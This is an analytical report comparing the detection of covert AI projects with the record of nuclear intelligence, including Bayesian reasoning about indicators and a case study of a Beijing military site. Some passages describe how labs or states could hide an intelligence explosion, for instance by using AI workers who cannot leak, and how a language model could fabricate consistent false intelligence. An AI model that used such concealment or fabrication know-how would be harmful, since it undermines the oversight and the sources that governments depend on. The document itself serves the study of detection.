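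| The company seals off teams and restricts access to research | It fears thieves or competitors, or is obeying a new law | The rules suddenly cover only the people automating research |
| Research hiring stops while research spending rises | The company is cutting costs, or AI tools handle routine coding | Junior researchers move to unrelated work while a few senior ones stay |
| Internal results are far ahead of the products on sale | Safety tests, legal problems or high running costs are delaying a release | Large gaps appear in several unrelated fields at once |

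Moved compute is hard to detect, even though it sounds like the best of these signs because an analyst can try to calculate it. Suppose a company has 500,000 H100e, and the analyst thinks 200,000 serve customers and 100,000 are training the next model. That leaves 200,000 unexplained. But if the customer estimate could be off by a factor of two either way, the unexplained part could be anywhere from zero to 300,000. Ordinary experiments could also account for all of it.

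Secrecy is weaker evidence because it has many ordinary causes. Hiring is more informative if the analyst has a good record of the laboratory's normal hiring rate. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at frontier laboratories grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. If one laboratory suddenly stopped hiring while its competitors kept hiring and its own results kept improving, that would deserve attention. If the whole industry stopped at once, the most likely explanation would be that AI across the industry had become good at programming.

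A released model can also reveal hidden progress in efficiency, though this evidence comes late. If the model performs much better than expected for its training compute, or costs far less to run than similar models, its developer has probably found better methods or better data. A low price alone doesn't show this, because a company may sell at a loss to win customers.

AI Frontiers recommends that governments track new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from less data as closely as they track chips. The recommendation is sensible, but outsiders can't count these advances as they can chips, so an intelligence service would still depend on insiders and stolen experiment logs.

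### Whether an intelligence explosion could stay secret

A laboratory would have strong reasons to hide an intelligence explosion. Publicity could lead a rival state to sabotage the laboratory, competitors to speed up, or its own government to take control. The laboratory could also keep selling last year's model, which would bring in money and make the company look normal.

AI workers would make secrecy easier. They don't go home, change employers or talk to journalists, and their owner can read everything they write and erase what they remember. A few senior people could direct thousands of them, so few humans might know the whole plan. Scher expects AI researchers to be considerably harder to detect than human ones, because anyone with a model's files can copy the model, and the smaller models run on consumer hardware.

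A human witness might not be believed either. AI companies and their employees have made so many dramatic claims that one more post about runaway progress would persuade few people. The witness would need logs or test results, which the company would guard most carefully.

There are also good arguments that such progress would be hard to hide. Current laboratories have hundreds or thousands of employees, many of whom would notice it before AI replaced enough of them to keep it secret. Private companies also have to raise enormous sums, and investors want to see products and growing revenue. A company that kept its best model to itself would have to persuade investors in private, which would spread the secret, or find a government to pay.

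An AI workforce would also make a company's research more vulnerable to hacking. AI researchers record their work as text on the company's computers, whereas human researchers keep many of their ideas in their heads and discuss them in person. A foreign hacker who got into those computers could read almost the entire research program. The company could reduce that risk by isolating the network, but this would make the network harder for its own staff to use.

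The secret would be hard to keep indefinitely from a major intelligence service, but a fast intelligence explosion might need only a few months of secrecy. A private company that depends on investors and a large human staff would probably leak enough for outsiders to suspect something. A government-funded project at a large, well-known data center would be much harder to recognize, because it could run its big experiments without buying chips or constructing a building, and the state could control the few people who knew.

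## What the record against nuclear programs shows

Governments have been searching for each other's secret nuclear weapons programs since 1941, and their record is the best evidence of how well a state might detect a covert AI project. Nuclear analysts have one advantage that AI analysts lack, because a bomb needs uranium or plutonium in a form that is hard to make, and making it leaves physical traces.

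### The traces of a nuclear program

Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. An enrichment plant raises that share, usually to about 90 percent for a weapon. A reactor creates plutonium inside its uranium fuel, and a chemical plant then separates the plutonium from the used fuel.

Monitoring concentrates on the stage when a state acquires nuclear material because the next stage, assembling a bomb, is hard to observe. The MIT nuclear engineer Scott Kemp points out in MIT News' *Explained* that once a state has enough material, its engineers could assemble a bomb in an office building or even a big kitchen. Allison and Herzog (2025) give much the same reason for the long-standing focus on material in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*.

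Reactors are easier to detect. They produce a lot of heat, which infrared satellites can pick up in buildings, rivers or the sea, and small amounts of radioactive xenon and krypton escape into the air. According to Stanford HAI's *Thermal Satellite Imagery for the Detection and Monitoring of Nuclear Weapons* (2024), analysts used thermal images to conclude that a dormant North Korean reactor was probably running again. They already knew where the reactor was, though, and searching a whole country is much slower because one analyst can examine only about 100 square kilometers of sharp imagery a day.

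Modern enrichment plants are harder to find. They spin uranium gas in centrifuges, fast-turning cylinders that separate uranium-235 from the slightly heavier uranium-238. The gas is below atmospheric pressure, so a leaky pipe usually draws air in rather than letting uranium out. Any uranium that does escape forms a dust that comes only from uranium processing. Kemp would like to place cheap dust detectors all over a country, but he told MIT News that they would have to be extremely sensitive. Detection is much easier inside the building, where an inspector's cotton swab may pick up particles that show how highly the plant has enriched its uranium.

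Enrichment plants have also shrunk. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) quotes Kemp's comparison of the wartime plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, with the centrifuge plants that were possible by the 1960s. The Oak Ridge plant employed some 12,000 people, covered 44 acres and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that enriched enough uranium for one bomb a year. It would fit in a school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), Kemp sees evidence that even developing countries now have the technical ability to make nuclear weapons.

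Finished nuclear-explosive material gives off very little radiation. The National Academies' *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* estimates that sensors can detect the material only within about 100 meters, even without shielding. A building the size of a house could hold enough of it for hundreds of weapons, and it needs almost no maintenance.

Nuclear tests are at the other extreme. An underground explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, while an earthquake usually slides blocks of rock past each other, so the two produce different seismic waves. The international test-ban organization combines seismic readings with recordings of low-frequency sound in the air and sea, and with air samples that can prove a blast was nuclear. But this evidence comes only after the state has built a bomb.

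### Accounting for material, and breakout time

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, don't have to search for material that a state has declared. They check the state's accounts, using seals, cameras, measurements and operating records. The basic rule at an enrichment plant is that all the uranium-235 going in has to come out somewhere:

Uranium-235 in the feed = uranium-235 in the product + uranium-235 in the waste

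In an example from the National Academies, a plant turns 1,000 kg of natural uranium into 4 kg of highly enriched uranium and 996 kg of waste. The feed contains 7.1 kg of uranium-235, of which 3.6 kg ends up in the enriched uranium and 3.5 kg in the waste. If the operator hid 1 kg of the enriched uranium, the accounts would be short by 0.9 kg of uranium-235.

The IAEA measures such losses in "significant quantities", each roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacturing. The agency also estimates conversion time, which is how long a state with everything else ready would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts. The 2001 edition of the IAEA glossary gives the agency's timeliness goals, which set how soon inspectors should detect a sudden diversion.

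| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, not in used fuel | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days for metal, 1–3 weeks for other forms | 1 month |
| The same materials inside used reactor fuel | Same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium below 20% enrichment | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

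The one-month goal is longer than the conversion time in the same row, so a state that removed material just after an inspection could finish the metal parts before the next one. It would still have to assemble the bomb. *Adequacy of IAEA's safeguards for achieving timely detection* also argues that the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium are about eight times too high. If so, inspectors could miss the loss of enough material for a bomb.

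Nuclear inspectors have agreed-upon standards for misses and false alarms, which AI analysts lack. For its accounting checks, the IAEA plans for a 90 percent chance of detecting a diversion of nuclear material where it wants high confidence and 20 percent where it accepts low confidence. It usually limits false alarms to 5 percent.

South Africa was the best test of this kind of accounting. It built six bombs in the 1980s, dismantled them, and disclosed them in 1993. To check that it had declared all its material, inspectors then obtained the enrichment plant's old operating records, recalculated its output day by day, interviewed staff and measured samples of the waste. According to the National Academies, the result matched the declaration to within 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, or about 5 percent. Even with complete cooperation, the remaining uncertainty was about one bomb's worth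 of material.

The uncertainty grows with the size of the program. Scientists can estimate a reactor's lifetime plutonium production from changes in its graphite, with an error as low as 2 percent. For the American reactors at Hanford, 2 percent would be well over a ton, or more than 150 significant quantities. A small percentage error in a count of the world's AI chips would likewise be a large number of chips.

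Breakout time is how long a state would need, once it decided to build a bomb, to produce enough weapon-grade material for one. For a state that enriches uranium:

Breakout time = enrichment work remaining ÷ work the plant can do per day

The work left to reach 90 percent shrinks faster than the gap in enrichment percentages. In the example above, 1,000 kg of natural uranium becomes 4 kg at 90 percent. At 60 percent, about 6 kg is left, so the plant has removed nearly all the unwanted uranium and done about 99 percent of the work.

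The 2015 nuclear deal was meant to keep Iran's breakout time at a year or more. By 2024, after the United States left the deal and Iran expanded its enrichment, American officials estimated it at one or two weeks. Iran would have needed longer to build a usable weapon. But other governments would have needed part of those one or two weeks to notice the breakout, so a short breakout time can leave almost no warning time.

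### From the Manhattan Project to Iraq

By the autumn of 1941, Soviet agents in Britain had told Moscow that British scientists considered an atomic bomb feasible. The first American test came almost four years later, in July 1945. Before the test, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed on details of the plutonium bomb's design. Moscow had no satellites to photograph Oak Ridge, so it depended on agents. It was slow to act on their reports, partly because some officials suspected a trick.

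The United States had no comparable source inside the Soviet program. In July 1949 the CIA judged that the first Soviet bomb would most probably arrive in mid-1953, and in mid-1950 at the earliest. The Soviet Union tested one on August 29, 1949. Five days later, an American weather plane flying between Japan and Alaska collected radioactive debris on its filters, and laboratory analysis confirmed the test. The sensors worked very well, but the estimate they corrected was almost four years too late. On September 20, when the analysis was nearly complete, another part of the government was still circulating the 1953 date.

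Iraq's uranium enrichment program in the 1980s shows that a state can hide a very large project. Iraq spent billions of dollars and pursued several enrichment methods. Its plant at Tarmiya was about 3.5 km on each side, and a Yugoslav company did the civil construction. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared sites while the secret work went on elsewhere. One of its main methods used giant magnets, as the United States had during the Second World War, and Western analysts weren't looking for such an outdated technique.

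The program came to light only after Iraq lost the Gulf War. An Iraqi defector described the magnets, and in June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks carrying them away. By then the program was about nine years old. Iraq had not yet made enough material for a bomb, but without the war, other governments might not have found out before it had.

In 2002, American intelligence wrongly judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear program, largely because Iraq had tried to buy high-strength aluminum tubes that could serve as centrifuge parts. Experts at the US Department of Energy correctly thought the tubes were for artillery rockets. Documents describing an Iraqi uranium purchase from Niger were forged. On March 7, 2003, the IAEA reported that it had found no sign of a revived program. The United States invaded less than two weeks later, and its own investigators eventually concluded that the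 nuclear program had ended in 1991.

Hansen (2011), in *Intelligence and Nuclear Proliferation*, describes weak human reporting on Iraq's weapons programs. Former CIA director George Tenet acknowledged that the agency had relied heavily on technical data and other countries' services, and had too few sources of its own. The best-known informant, "Curveball", worked for German intelligence, so the Americans had to judge his honesty secondhand. They had serious doubts about him and had not resolved them when Secretary of State Colin Powell used his claims at the UN. Curveball's most famous claims concerned biological weapons, but weak human reporting also affected the wider case against Iraq.

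Analysts underestimated Iraq's nuclear program in 1991, which probably contributed to the false alarm in 2002. They had good reason to fear repeating the mistake, and Iraq's past deception made its denials hard to believe.

### Libya, Syria and North Korea

Libya bought much of its program from a black market run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Hansen reports that the CIA recruited a Swiss businessman in 2000 to track and undermine the network. Information from him and his associates led to the seizure of centrifuge parts on their way to Libya in 2003, about six years after Libya's first purchases. The CIA also sabotaged some of the equipment the network shipped. Libya gave up the program in December 2003, before it had a working enrichment plant. This is the best example of a procurement source giving useful warning, and it depended on someone inside the supplier network rather than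 inside the Libyan government.

Syria built a reactor near Al-Kibar inside an ordinary-looking building, without a cooling tower or visible power lines, so satellite photographs gave no clear sign of its purpose. In 2007, after Syria had been working on the site for about six years, Israel gave the United States photographs taken inside the building, which showed a reactor that matched a North Korean design. Israel bombed the reactor that September, apparently before it had started operating, and Syria cleared away the remains before inspectors arrived. The inspectors still found uranium particles in 2008.

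North Korea's enrichment plant became known because the government chose to show it. Reports of dealings with the Khan network had emerged in 2002. In 2008, according to Physics Today's *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, there were reports of highly enriched uranium traces on North Korean documents, but still no evidence of a plant. In November 2010, North Korean officials showed the American scientist Siegfried Hecker a hall that they said held 2,000 centrifuges. The hall was at Yongbyon, the most closely watched nuclear site in the country, in a building that had previously made reactor fuel. North Korea had installed the centrifuges after expelling inspectors in April 2009.

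That hall may be the most relevant case for an AI analyst. Satellites photographed the building for months, and analysts knew the country wanted to enrich uranium, but they did not know the building's purpose had changed. A state that moved a secret AI project into an existing data center would present the same problem, with even less construction to notice.

### Iran before and after the strikes

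An Iranian opposition group publicly revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, about two years after construction began. American intelligence reportedly knew about it already. In September 2009 the United States, Britain and France exposed a second plant, Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom. Iran had told the IAEA about it a few days earlier, probably because it realized that foreign intelligence agencies had found it. Those agencies had been following the project for several years. Fordow began enriching uranium around the end of 2011, so governments had at least two years to respond.

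Intelligence services found both plants, and inspectors then measured what was there. Kemp told MIT News that the most powerful insights into Iran's program came from traditional intelligence, not IAEA inspections. The rules in force after the 2015 deal also let inspectors follow up a tip without waiting for Iran to declare a site, and under those rules they made at least 60 visits to places outside the declared nuclear program.

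Much of this visibility disappeared after Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent, which inspectors have been unable to verify since. Assuming that all of it is at 60 percent, the number of significant quantities is:

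440.9 × 0.60 ÷ 25 ≈ 10.6

This is consistent with IAEA director general Rafael Grossi's warning that the stockpile could be enough for up to ten bombs. Inspectors are supposed to verify such material every month.

Fighting resumed in February 2026, and the IAEA stopped all its inspections in Iran. In June the IAEA (2026) told its governing board that it had lost "continuity of knowledge", meaning it could no longer trace the material at the bombed sites from its last verified measurement. By then, inspectors had returned to the Bushehr power plant, which matters much less because it uses low-enriched Russian fuel.

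An enrichment plant is also unaccounted for. Iran declared it on June 12, 2025, and the IAEA planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began. Diplomats think the plant is in a tunnel network at Isfahan, but *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 2026) cites a confidential report in which the agency acknowledged that it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that on November 19 the United States and three European countries accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran says talks on monitoring can't proceed while it faces threats of attack.

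The U.S. government has also offered up to $20 million for information about the program. It is again looking for someone who knows where the material is, after decades of investment in satellites, air sampling and inspections.

### Who gave the warning

| Program | First clear evidence | When it arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Soviet agents | Almost four years before the first test |
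| Soviet bomb | Radioactive debris in air filters | Five days after the first test |
| Iraq before 1991 | Defector, then inspectors | About nine years after work began |
| Iraq, 2002–2003 | Procurement records, forged documents, informants | False alarm |
| Libya | Agents in the supply network | About six years after the first purchases, before a plant was working |
| Syria | Photographs taken inside the building | About six years after work began, apparently before operation |
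| North Korea's centrifuge hall | Government's own disclosure | After the centrifuges were in place |
| Iran, Natanz | Opposition group; intelligence services reportedly knew earlier | About two years after construction began |
| Iran, Fordow | Intelligence services, by methods still partly secret | At least two years before enrichment began |

People or material from inside gave the first clear evidence of at least four of the eight real programs or plants: the Manhattan Project, Iraq, Libya and Syria. Natanz may be a fifth, though the opposition group that revealed it never fully explained its sources. A remote sensor clearly provided the first evidence in only one case, in 1949. Sensors and inspectors were much more useful afterward, for confirming a report or measuring a known site.

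That supports the National Academies' judgment that human intelligence is the surest way to find a hidden stockpile. But the table is a poor guide to detection rates, because it leaves out undiscovered programs and intelligence services don't publish everything they know about the ones they have found. Human and procurement sources also caused most of the false alarm over Iraq, so such evidence needs independent confirmation.

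Showing a rival the evidence can make the next project harder to detect. In 1995 American satellites spotted India preparing a nuclear test, and American diplomats used the images to press India to stop. India learned what the satellites could see and hid its preparations more carefully in 1998. Its tests that May surprised Washington.

Monitoring has tended to improve only after a failure. Allison and Herzog trace the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it, to the discovery of Iraq's program. Governments began combining trade, shipping and network data after the Khan network was discovered. If AI monitoring follows the same pattern, the first serious failure could come before the best methods are in use, and a fast-moving AI project might not leave time for a second attempt at detection.

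### Nuclear and AI projects compared

| Signature | Nuclear program | AI project | Easier to detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials | Enriched uranium or plutonium, which leave unique particles | Chips that companies buy by the million | Nuclear up close; AI at the chip factory |
| Facilities | Hot reactors, but centrifuge plants that can be very small | Frontier sites using hundreds of megawatts, but research clusters that fit in an ordinary building | AI at the frontier; neither when small |
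| Civilian use | Most power reactors use uranium at about 3–5%, far below weapon grade | Same chips, buildings and often models | Nuclear |
| Testing | An explosion that distant sensors can detect | Software tests inside the data center | Nuclear |
| Copying | Stolen designs still leave the thief without material | Copied weights provide the model itself | Nuclear |
| Experts | Thousands for a large program, a few dozen for a small centrifuge plant | Thousands or tens of thousands at the frontier, perhaps far fewer as AI takes over research | Similar today |
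| Inspections | Treaty obligations, declared material and site visits | No international system | Nuclear |

Civilian use is probably the biggest difference between tracking AI and tracking a nuclear program. Allison and Herzog write that a state that wants a bomb can hedge by building up its abilities under a civilian program, hide a weapons program, or sprint openly. A hedging nuclear state still has to produce weapon-grade material at some point, and that step has few innocent explanations. A country with a large commercial AI industry is hedging whether it intends to or not, and it may never have to take a step that looks different from ordinary business.

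The advantage in inspections is political, so governments could reduce it. Scher points out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and proposes permanent auditors at leading AI developers. These auditors would still have nothing as definite as a kilogram of uranium to count. They would have to judge whether a piece of code was dangerous research, and two competent auditors might disagree.

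### Whether AI is harder to detect

Scher argues that AI research is harder to find than past weapons programs because its physical footprint is so small. The comparison with nuclear material strengthens this argument, because AI has no known equivalent of the minimum amount of material that physics requires for a bomb. The IAEA's "significant quantities", the approximate amounts of nuclear material from which a bomb could be made, are the same in its 2022 glossary as in the 2001 edition.

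If a dangerous capability needs 100,000 H100e today and algorithmic efficiency triples every year, it will need about 33,000 next year and 11,000 the year after, close to the size at which satellites stop reliably finding data centers. An inspector would have to keep lowering the AI equivalent of a significant quantity, without knowing exactly how fast.

A frontier AI project may be easier to detect than a small nuclear program because it needs far more equipment. A centrifuge plant can run on one diesel generator, and the uranium it produces can sit in a warehouse for years without power. A large AI cluster needs power and cooling for as long as it runs, and almost all of the best chips come from a few suppliers. Wasil and colleagues think existing methods could plausibly detect large AI infrastructure, although a state might try to avoid detection by putting a data center inside a power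 plant, making its own chips or using old ones.

Both arguments can be right about different projects. A state that has to train the world's largest model must build and supply something roughly like the Manhattan Project's Oak Ridge complex, while a state that can reach the same capability with better methods on a few thousand chips needs something closer to a centrifuge plant the size of a cafeteria. Enrichment plants took about 20 years to shrink that much. Current estimates of algorithmic progress suggest that the facilities needed for a particular AI capability could shrink similarly in a few years, though training frontier models may keep requiring larger sites.

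A site's large size also helps analysts only if they recognize its purpose. Although Tarmiya covered more than 12 square kilometers and foreign builders had worked there, Western intelligence did not identify it as an enrichment plant before the war. Iraq had to conceal what the plant was for, whereas a covert AI project could share a site that openly serves customers.

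## Combining the evidence and judging confidence

Intelligence services seldom get evidence as conclusive as the photographs from inside Syria's reactor. An analyst usually has a few weaker signs, such as missing chips or an informant's story, and must judge from them how likely it is that a covert AI project exists. The standard method is Bayes' rule. The analyst starts with a probability, called the prior, and adjusts it according to how much more often the new evidence appears when there is a covert project than when there isn't.

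### From one sign to a probability

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a rival has a covert project. A certain indicator appears in 80 percent of real cases and 10 percent of innocent ones. Among 1,000 imaginary rivals, 50 would have a project, and the analyst would see the indicator in 40 of them. The other 950 would have none, but the indicator would still appear in 95. After one sighting, the probability is therefore:

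40 ÷ (40 + 95) ≈ 30%

It is easier to add more evidence by using odds. A 5 percent chance is the same as odds of 1 to 19, and each new piece of evidence changes the odds like this:

New odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if a project exists ÷ chance if none exists)

If an indicator appears in 80 percent of real cases and 10 percent of innocent ones, seeing it multiplies the odds that a case is real by 8 (80 ÷ 10). A search that doesn't find it multiplies those odds by about 0.22 (20 ÷ 90).

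| Evidence | Odds that a project exists | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| One sighting | 8 to 19 | 30% |
| Two independent sightings | 64 to 19 | 77% |
| One sighting and a second report that repeats it | 8 to 19 | 30% |
| One sighting and an equally good independent search that finds nothing | 1.8 to 19 | 9% |
| One search that finds nothing | 0.2 to 19 | 1% |

The indicator's 80 percent hit rate does not mean there is an 80 percent chance that a project exists, though the two are easily confused. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) warns of the same confusion with software that detects AI-written essays. In its example, only about 16 percent of flagged essays are AI-written, because humans wrote most of the essays being checked.

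Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets out the standard terms that American intelligence agencies use for these probabilities. A 30 percent chance is "unlikely" and a 77 percent chance is "likely". Analysts state their confidence separately, because one estimate of 30 percent may be based on error rates from hundreds of known cases and another on numbers that the analyst guessed.

### Where the numbers come from

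No government has publicly exposed a covert AI project, so there is no record of how common they are, and the prior is mostly judgment. With a prior of 1 percent, one sighting raises the probability of a covert project to about 7 percent, and two raise it to 39 percent. With a prior of 20 percent, the same sightings raise it to 67 and 94 percent. Two competent analysts who agree about all the evidence could therefore give a minister opposite advice because they started with different priors.

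Some writers give reasons for a higher starting figure. The Jamestown Foundation (2025) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly every mental task, defines the Chinese Communist Party's AI strategy, citing a 2017 state plan that already covered general AI. The plan is good evidence of ambition but weak evidence of a hidden project, since China published it.

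The Washington Times (2025) quotes a member of the U.S.-China Commission, which advises Congress, as saying of China's AI developers, "I assume that their best is behind the curtain," and adding that Americans should assume this at all times. That may be a sensible rule for planning defenses, but as an estimate it sets the prior at 100 percent, which no evidence can lower.

Analysts can sometimes measure how often an indicator appears in innocent cases. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) studied how to find clusters of only 16 H100s from electricity records. With cooling, such a cluster draws about 26 kW day and night, as much as 20 American households. In a sample of 796 buildings averaging at least 50 kW, only six had a similarly flat load.

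A national model of 492,000 such buildings gives about eight flat loads, while the rate in the smaller sample would give about 3,700. The sample was not random, so the lower figure may be closer to the truth, but the strength of a flat load as evidence depends heavily on which figure is right. A cluster behind the meter of a much larger customer would not produce a flat load.

Parshall also describes how the Canadian utility BC Hydro compared the power on its lines with customers' meter readings to find cannabis growers who were stealing electricity. It eventually cut the theft by more than 80 percent. At the peak there were roughly 4,000 sites, each probably using about as much power as a 16-chip cluster. Utilities can learn from police raids which of their suspicions were right, but a foreign intelligence service rarely gets such confirmation, so it has few known cases for estimating its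 error rates.

### Shared sources, deception and expectations

A second sighting raises the estimate to 77 percent only if it is independent of the first. Two agents may have heard the same rumor, or two agencies may have bought the same satellite image. Sources can also overlap partly. Suppose that after the first report, a second follows in 90 percent of real cases and 60 percent of innocent ones. The second report then multiplies the odds by only 1.5, raising the probability from 30 to 39 percent. Analysts therefore need to trace each report back to the person or sensor that produced it, which is difficult when agencies conceal their sources from one another.

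A rival can also change the error rates on purpose. If it hides its project so well that the indicator appears in only 20 percent of real cases, a search that finds nothing only lowers the probability from 5 percent to 4.5 percent, rather than to 1 percent. It can also plant false signs, perhaps to look stronger than it is or to draw attention away from the real site. If these raise the indicator's rate in innocent cases from 10 to 40 percent, one sighting raises the probability to only 10 percent.

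One deception can produce several signs that seem independent. Mulligan describes how an informant could give a language model the names of colleagues, the structure of an office and his own past reports, and get back invented intelligence consistent with all of it. He could also add details of his handler's personality and usual questions. AI-generated photographs and documents could then seem to confirm the story. An article from the Modern War Institute, a research center at West Point, says that advanced AI could insert fake images into a satellite feed. In Ukraine, both armies already use decoys that copy the appearance, radar signature and heat of real equipment.

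Expectations can distort the estimate even if every report is honest. The Modern War Institute recounts that after American aircraft collected debris from the first Soviet atomic test, some senior officials "did not believe, or did not want to believe" that the American monopoly was over. They accepted it only after seeing more evidence. In the false alarm over Iraq, officials expected a weapons program and saw one that did not exist.

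As one safeguard, analysts can write down before a search how likely each result would be if there were a project and if there were none. An analyst who counts a discovery as strong evidence of a project then has to accept that finding nothing is evidence against one.

### The Beijing military complex

In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Joe Webster of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, suggests that a huge military site outside Beijing could shelter a secret AI data center. The post seems to have first appeared in The China-Russia Report, a newsletter Webster edits. It mentions his interview in the War on the Rocks podcast episode *Will Slow and Steady Win the AI Race with China?* (2025), so he wrote it no earlier than mid-August 2025.

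Many news reports about the site rely on the same source. Global Construction Review's *China building 'doomsday fortress' 10 times bigger than Pentagon*, DefenseMirror's *China Building New Military Command Center* and articles in Asia Times and AsiaNews (2025) all relay one Financial Times story from January 2025, so an analyst should count them as a single report. The Financial Times had two kinds of evidence, satellite images and interviews with current and former American officials.

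| Reported fact | How it could fit a secret data center | Other explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Site of about 6 square km, with more than 100 cranes | Room for a very large campus | A headquarters or training base also needs space |
| Deep excavations | Computers out of satellites' view | Bunkers for military and political leaders |
| Guards, and signs against drones and photography | Cover for a secret project | Normal security at a military site |
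| Lake nearby | Cooling water that also masks heat | The planners may have had no use for it |

Most of the officials and experts these outlets quote expect the site to be a wartime command center. A former US intelligence official told the Financial Times that it would probably replace an older complex in the Western Hills, near Beijing. Asia Times quotes Hsu Yen-chi, a researcher in Taipei, who thinks the site looks more like an administrative headquarters or a large training base than a nuclear bunker. China's embassy in Washington said it was not aware of the details.

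Webster's argument from size is weak. He compares the site with a Meta data center of about 92 acres in Louisiana, but 92 acres appears to be the floor area of Meta's buildings. Meta's land covers about 2,250 acres, more than the Beijing site's 1,500. A data center also doesn't need so much room. Parshall estimates that 20,000 H100s and their cooling would take up a little over 5,000 square meters, less than 0.1 percent of the Beijing site. Many ordinary bases could therefore hold them.

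Webster acknowledges that there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing at the site, and describes his search as preliminary and non-specialist. He adds, correctly, that the Party would try to conceal any evidence. Finding nothing should therefore lower the estimated probability of such computing only a little, but the expected concealment is no reason to raise it.

The prior for one particular site must also be much lower than that for a covert project anywhere in China. If the chance of a project somewhere is 5 percent and ten places could hide it equally well, the chance for each is 0.5 percent. The site's size, secrecy and digging hardly change that estimate, because nearly all of this evidence would be just as likely at a command center. Two independent sightings of the strong indicator in the earlier example would raise the estimate for the site to only about 24 percent.

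China could also run a secret project in one of its many known data centers, without building a new bunker. Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) maps AI data centers in China and examines their military links, so its list is probably a better starting point than a search for new bunkers.

Several kinds of evidence could still change the estimate for the Beijing site.

| Evidence | Would raise the estimate | Would lower it |
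|---|---|---|
| Power | New substations or generators for hundreds of megawatts | A finished site with a supply suited to offices and bunkers |
| Cooling | Large chillers, or a lake that stays unusually warm in winter | A lake as cold as others nearby once the site is in use |
| Chips | Purchase or delivery records for units based there | Tracing China's unexplained chips to other owners |
| People | AI engineers moving to the site | A reliable insider who has seen the underground rooms and describes only command posts |

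Power use is probably the most useful of these signs. Parshall assumes that hidden computers would be noticeable if they used more than a fifth of their host site's electricity. A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs about 130 MW, so the site would have to draw at least 650 MW to hide it, far more than a headquarters is likely to need. Only about fifty industrial sites in the United States draw the 150 MW needed to hide even a cluster of 20,000. The Chinese army could put its own generators underground, but most kinds would need regular fuel deliveries.

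### Who assesses foreign AI

The United States has no single public body in charge of estimating foreign AI progress, and the 2025 AI Action Plan divided the job among several. CAISI covers released models, while evidence about hidden projects has to come from the intelligence agencies. President Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum also called for a review of intelligence priorities, but with a focus on foreign threats to the US AI industry.

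Recent laws deal more with how the government uses and protects AI than with how it assesses a rival's. The defense act for 2026 created a Pentagon steering committee on future AI. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the committee would have to study technologies that could lead to AGI and propose a policy for the military's own use of them. The text published by the Senate Intelligence Committee also bans DeepSeek's products from intelligence agencies' systems. An act for 2025 set up an AI Security Center.

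Two proposals from 2026 would assign the task more directly. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee in June would have the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer set up a group of analysts to continuously monitor China's progress toward AGI. With Honor (2026), an organization that supports military veterans in Congress, listed a plan to add an assessment of that progress to the Pentagon's annual report on China's military. The final defense bill for 2027 was not yet public in early December 2026. Lawmakers were still considering both ideas, which suggests that existing arrangements had left a gap, at least at the Pentagon.

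Koopmanschap and Barten point out that public information gives no good estimate of what intelligence agencies achieve by combining all their methods. The public record is mostly unflattering, from the DeepSeek surprise to former officials' complaints, but successful assessments would probably stay classified. Mulligan criticizes the way headquarters tells officers abroad what to look for. The system responds to questions that someone has already thought to ask, which poorly suits a technology that changes within months.

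Even less is public about how China assesses American AI. Asia Society's *China 5* describes Chinese companies that use AI and commercial satellite images to track American military forces. These companies could presumably watch American data centers the same way, and Epoch AI's public database already gives the locations of many of those centers. But there seems to be no public account of which Chinese agency assesses American AI laboratories or what it has concluded.

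### Whether AI tools help

AI can search satellite images, shipping records and scientific papers much faster than people can, so it should help analysts find possible signs of a rival's progress. It is less clear whether AI helps them decide which signs are real. Mulligan cites a system that used faces and eye movements to distinguish liars from truthful people with 98 percent accuracy in a laboratory, but expects it to do worse in the field.

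Even at 98 percent accuracy, many of the system's accusations would be false if most informants were honest. Suppose 50 of 1,000 informants are lying, and the system is equally accurate with liars and honest people. It would flag 49 liars and 19 honest informants, so more than a quarter of its accusations would be false. If its accuracy fell to 80 percent in the field, it would flag 40 liars and 190 honest people, and an agency that trusted it would lose far more good sources than bad ones.

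AI tools can also make separate reports less independent. If three agencies use the same model to examine their images, it may make the same mistake for all of them, so their agreement would add little confidence. The Modern War Institute expects AI to help states hide things as well as find them, and expects any advantage to be short-lived and hard to recognize at the time.

The 2026 act requires each intelligence agency to track how well its AI tools perform, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602 ("Artificial intelligence development and usage by intelligence community")*. If the agencies tested the tools on sites whose purpose they already know, including some their owners tried to disguise, they could measure the hit and false-alarm rates needed for Bayes' rule, but they would still have to guess the prior probability.

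## How much warning each kind of project would give

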